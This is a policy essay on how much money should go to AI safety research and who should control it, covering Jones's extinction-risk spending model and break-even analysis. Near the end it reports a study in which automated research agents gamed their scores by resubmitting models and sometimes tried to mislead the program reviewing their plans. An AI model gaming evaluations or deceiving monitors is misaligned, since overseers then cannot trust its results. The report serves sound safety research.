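Companies can do some safety research much better than outsiders because they have unreleased models, training records and enough chips to repeat an experiment at full scale. For example, Anthropic searched its past evaluations for unauthorised access, and no university had the records to do the same. OpenAI argues that safety work has to be closely integrated with building a model. Company researchers can also change the next training run when they find a problem.

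The company also controls what the public learns. Suppose it spends $5 million on a study and learns that a safeguard in its best-selling model fails in a third of attempts. The result would help every developer that uses a similar safeguard, but publishing it might cost the company $500 million in sales. Its managers could fix the fault quietly, delay the paper or stop funding that line of research. An independent laboratory could publish without losing sales and pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI itself wants outsiders to work on theories that would still be useful if today's methods stopped working.

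People outside an AI company can still depend on it. Koivula and Tlaie point out that a small assessor may rely on contracts with one AI company, and that its staff may own shares in a company they once worked for or hope to work there later. They compare this to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Their remedies include rotating assessors after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference. Research grants need similar protections, above all a contract that gives the funder no veto over publication. Delaying publication by 90 days would usually give a developer enough time to repair a dangerous flaw.

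The forum post *Independent AGI Safety Companies* proposes a cleaner separation, in which governments would fund companies to develop safeguards for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) but forbid them to build such systems. Employees would then have no product of their own to protect. But these companies could also certify other developers' systems and block unsafe releases, and a company that invented a monitoring tool might be too ready to approve models that used it. An organisation that sells or promotes a safeguard should not also decide whether it is good enough.

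The choice of policy instrument largely determines how much research is done outside the companies. If companies spend all 30 of their units internally, outside researchers get only the governments' 3.3 units, a tenth of the total. If the law makes companies pay 10 of their 30 units into a common fund, outside researchers get up to 13.3 units, or 40%, and companies still pay nine tenths of the total. The companies would keep 20 units for work that requires their own staff and models. Outside researchers could do much less with their funding without a right of access to those models, which a licence could guarantee.

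### Choosing the projects

A company that chooses which research to fund may prefer problems that interest it or make it look responsible. In June 2026, Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). That research may be very useful, but it would not help keep a model inside its test environment. If a mandate counted anything with social value, a company could meet much of it with such grants.

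Government control has its own risks. *Beyond disclosure* raises the concern that, under India's mandate, companies might spend on visible government projects to win political favour, or direct money through obscure channels that benefit their own managers and shareholders. An AI company could also finance a minister's favourite laboratory, or pay a subsidiary for work it needed anyway and count that as research. Publishing grant lists and banning payments to related companies would make both harder.

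Expert panels are better placed to judge proposals, but a panel that waits for applications may never receive one on the most important problem. An outside review published by the National Human Genome Research Institute criticised the genetics ethics programme for lacking the leadership to set and pursue strong priorities. An AI fund could reserve half its money for problems that technical staff identify, including those that inspectors find during licence reviews, and leave the other half open to any good idea.

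## How much safety research is worth paying for

By the rule economists use to set such budgets, society should keep adding money to safety research until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability.

### Why the rule gives an amount

Suppose four research projects cost $1 billion each. The best would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, the second $4 billion, the third $1.5 billion and the fourth $0.6 billion. Society should pay for the first three and reject the fourth, so the right budget is $3 billion.

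If $3 billion of safety projects are worth funding, the right funding share depends on how much companies spend on all other AI research. If they spend $6 billion, the $3 billion is one third of total research spending. If they spend $27 billion, it is 10%, and a one-third rule would raise $13.5 billion, which is more than is worth spending. If they spend $3 billion, the same rule would raise only $1.5 billion and leave good projects unfunded.

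The right amount of safety research can change from year to year. If models became twice as dangerous, each project might prevent twice as much harm. The fourth project would then be worth $1.2 billion and should be funded.

### Jones's model

In practice, nobody has a list of projects with the harm each would prevent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk of the worst case, human extinction. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output (GDP) to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about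 $85,000.

In the model, a typical person divides income y over a period, normally ten years, between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(x) or survives. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces V because it lies in the future. At the best x, the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the value of the extra chance of survival.

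Jones assumes that the first dollars reduce the risk most:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the share of it that spending can remove is φ, and α measures how effective the spending is. The baseline puts no weight on future generations and assumes a risk of 1%, half of which spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part.

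| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

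More effective research can lower the best amount to spend, as in the 80% row, because less money then removes most of the risk.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs favoured spending at least 1%. But in 33% of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. His approximate condition for spending nothing is

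ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, T is the length of the period in years, and W is the most that removing all of that risk would be worth, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If research were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

### The same case in dollars

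The baseline looks much weaker in dollars. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. The risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000, or about 25 cents for each dollar spent.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of income, but in the model he compares it with ten years of income as if they were one. The T in his condition has the same effect. If spending a year's GDP halves a risk worth 0.6 years of GDP, the benefit is 0.3 years of GDP, which is less than the cost whether people pay it in one year or over ten. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

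Heavy spending is easier to defend if the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of that risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The table below keeps his other baseline assumptions and adds spending in steps of 5% of GDP a year for ten years.

| Step | Cost per person | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
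| First 5% of GDP | $42,500 | $14,600 | $73,200 |
| Next 5% | $42,500 | $10,400 | $51,800 |
| Next 5% | $42,500 | $7,300 | $36,600 |

At a 1% risk, even the first step costs more than it is worth. At 5%, the first two steps are worthwhile but the third isn't, so the best amount to spend is about 10% of GDP a year. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 2.5%. These calculations leave out discounting and the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, both of which would lower the best amount.

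The assumed effectiveness matters just as much. In the baseline, halving the removable risk takes a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, and the first billion dollars is hardly more productive than the average billion. The best early projects could easily do much better. Jones also gives a rougher estimate in which raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. This led him to a spending level of 1.8% of GDP, or 0.18% after the same correction for a ten-year period. That would still be about $52 billion a year, nearly 30 times what charities expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

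All these figures are shares of the whole economy. If other AI research cost $100 billion, spending $52 billion on safety would give a funding share of 34%. If other AI research cost $1 trillion, the share would be 5%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact right number.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) use another model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk is near the low end of AI experts' estimates. But they assume the payments would remove the risk completely. Their result is therefore the most that society should pay for complete safety, and research that removes only part of the risk is worth less.

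*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people. The risk would be lower if it had good reasons to cooperate with people instead. The objection affects only part of Jones's estimate, which also includes the risk of people using AI to create something like an engineered virus.

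### What $10 billion would have to achieve

Nobody knows how effective the research would be, but officials can calculate how effective it would have to be to justify its cost. In 2026, RAND applied this method, called break-even analysis, to a major national investment in making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. According to Society Speaks' summary, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the method tests whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An October 2025 RAND report used similar reasoning to compare ways of preventing AI disasters, limiting their damage and responding to them.

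For a $10 billion programme, the required fall in probability is $10 billion divided by the damage from the disaster:

| Disaster | Damage | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A severe cyberattack | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| A long failure of power and payment systems | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| One million deaths, at $10 million each | $10 trillion | 0.1 points |
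| The death of everyone in the United States | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 points |

The one-point fall in the second row is impossible if the chance of a trillion-dollar failure is only 0.5%. To be worth its cost, the programme would then also have to prevent other disasters or bring other benefits. If it made AI reliable enough for hospitals to gain $4 billion, for example, the required fall would drop to 0.6 points.

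The last row requires extinction risk to fall by only 0.0003 percentage points, or about one chance in 340,000, which nobody could observe. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $10 billion would lower the risk by about 0.00012 points, less than half the required amount. Sceptics and supporters could disagree about such numbers for years without evidence to settle the matter, so the first three rows are a better guide for a legislature.

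A $10 billion programme would be large for a research agency but small for the AI industry. It would equal about three years of US government spending on non-defence AI research. That spending was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, while private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Money for safety research could also be spent on other ways of preventing harm. In a 2026 paper on AI accidents, RAND recommends limiting how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour and keeping ways to run essential services without AI. If spending $1 billion on such measures prevented $5 billion of damage and spending the next $1 billion on research prevented $3 billion, the money should go to those measures first, although both would prevent more damage than they cost.

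### Whether money buys safety

Extra money for safety research may mostly raise salaries. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers earn $500,000 each and a new law doubles their total pay to $1 billion. If companies can find only 200 more qualified people in the first year, average pay rises to about $833,000 while the number of researchers grows by a fifth. According to Gan, Anthropic estimated from one week of rough labelling that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. Raising that share to one third would mean more than five times as much computing for safety, and people would have to plan and check the additional experiments.

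Another reason to raise a budget gradually is that new researchers need experienced ones to supervise them. Interest in the field is a smaller obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that more than 3,700 people applied for its policy fellowship, but policy applicants cannot quickly become experts in training models.

Returns to safety research also fall as the best ideas receive funding. In Gan's model, customers give up computing power to fund safety research, and their loss is the value of the services they forgo. Giving up 11.5% of those services lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 57.7%, or by 1.5 percentage points for each 1% of services. Increasing the share given up to 34.5% lowers the chance by only 0.7 points for each additional 1%, and increasing it further to 69.1% lowers the chance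 by 0.3 points for each additional 1%. How quickly returns fall depends on Gan's assumptions, but they probably fall to some extent in any field with a limited supply of good projects.

Some findings make models more capable as well as safer. Suppose a project lowers the risk of a disaster from 10% to 9% but also brings the next model forward by three months. If other researchers would have lowered the risk by half a percentage point in those months, the project's net reduction is only half a point. Gan's calculations suggest that regulators should look closely at this effect. With the 11.5% sacrifice, not knowing how productive safety research is adds at most 0.15 points of risk, while not knowing whether it also advances capabilities can add 5.9.

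A company may also use a safety improvement to take more risk. If it will accept a 1% chance of a serious accident and a new safeguard halves the danger, it might release a model that would be twice as dangerous without the safeguard, returning the risk to 1%. Economists call this risk compensation. Jones's model leaves it out because the danger in the model does not depend on how safe developers feel. The argument is a plausible prediction of how companies in a race would behave, not a measurement. A licence that fixed the acceptable risk of each project would not prevent risk compensation, but one that also limited capability or total risk could.

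*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Such research can be worse than none, because a developer that wrongly believes it has made a model safe will probably go ahead, while one that knows it has failed can stop.

### Automated safety researchers

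AI systems may relieve the shortage of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to correct ten known faults in small models. The faults included deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each fault. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and measured how much it improved the model on three to five tests. They shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had not seen.

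For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, plus the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

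The comparison favours the agents, which could learn from each attempt and keep the best of about 150 methods, while the people had one attempt and saw no results. The highest of 150 scores is also probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, and suggest that people should build the tests and refine the most promising methods.

The suggested division of labour would change what a safety budget can buy. Companies could quickly spend more on chips to correct faults they already know how to measure, without hiring in proportion. But the agents depended on good tests, and when they worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Companies also cannot test for a danger that nobody has noticed. Some dangers may appear only when a model works for several days, which would make hundreds of attempts slow and expensive.

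In an early trial on a much stronger model, an agent prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated safety assessment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The assessment covered only the ten faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether such improvements survive extensive further training.

A monitoring system and a second review found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating could produce the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues describe, especially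 on problems where people cannot easily check the answer. Experienced researchers would therefore remain scarce for the work that most needs their judgement.

### A fixed share or a list of problems

A fixed share has practical advantages, even though the economic rule gives an amount rather than a percentage. Companies and voters can understand a single percentage, and funding grows with the industry without a yearly vote. A company would also find it harder to argue in a bad year that safety research can wait, though it could still dispute which work counts.

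There is one case in which a fixed share is also the right answer economically. Let C be spending on all other AI research and S spending on safety. Suppose the harm at stake is kC, so it grows in proportion to C, and research prevents a fraction f of it that depends only on S/C. The benefit is then

kC × f(S/C),

and the next dollar prevents exactly a dollar of harm when k × f′(S/C) = 1, where f′ is the extra fraction that a small increase in S/C prevents. The best S/C is the same however large the industry becomes. If C doubles, S should double too.

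But one published finding can serve many developers, so safety spending does not always have to double when the industry does. The formula also does not justify choosing one third, because nobody has measured k or f.

Another weakness of a constant share is that it doesn't concentrate safety research early. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to a constant 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. A plan with the same cost to customers lowers it to 51.0% by giving safety more than a third of computing power at first, then returning to 5% about halfway through the development of more capable models. The advantage of starting high depends on early knowledge remaining useful as models change.

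Officials could spend early in this way if the budget were tied to specific problems. For example, the New Lines Institute (2026) wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit logical rules, for uses where mistakes are especially dangerous. It also wants working groups to plan research on how to measure the results. After two years, officials could judge whether the systems had become more reliable, and increase the budget or end it.

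Such a budget needs a list of problems drawn up in advance, which could omit a danger that first appears in next year's models. Companies could also bargain over each item every year, and one could claim that it had solved an expensive problem because its latest model passed a weak test.

A legislature could combine the two by setting a modest minimum share and adding money for listed problems. A 10% minimum would require the example company to spend at least $1.2 billion of its $12 billion research budget on safety. An expert body might find another $900 million of worthwhile work on containment and deception, which would raise the total to $2.1 billion, or 17.5%. Part of the minimum should fund open-ended research, which might reveal problems missing from the list. The additional money could rise quickly after an incident and fall when independent tests showed that a problem was under control.
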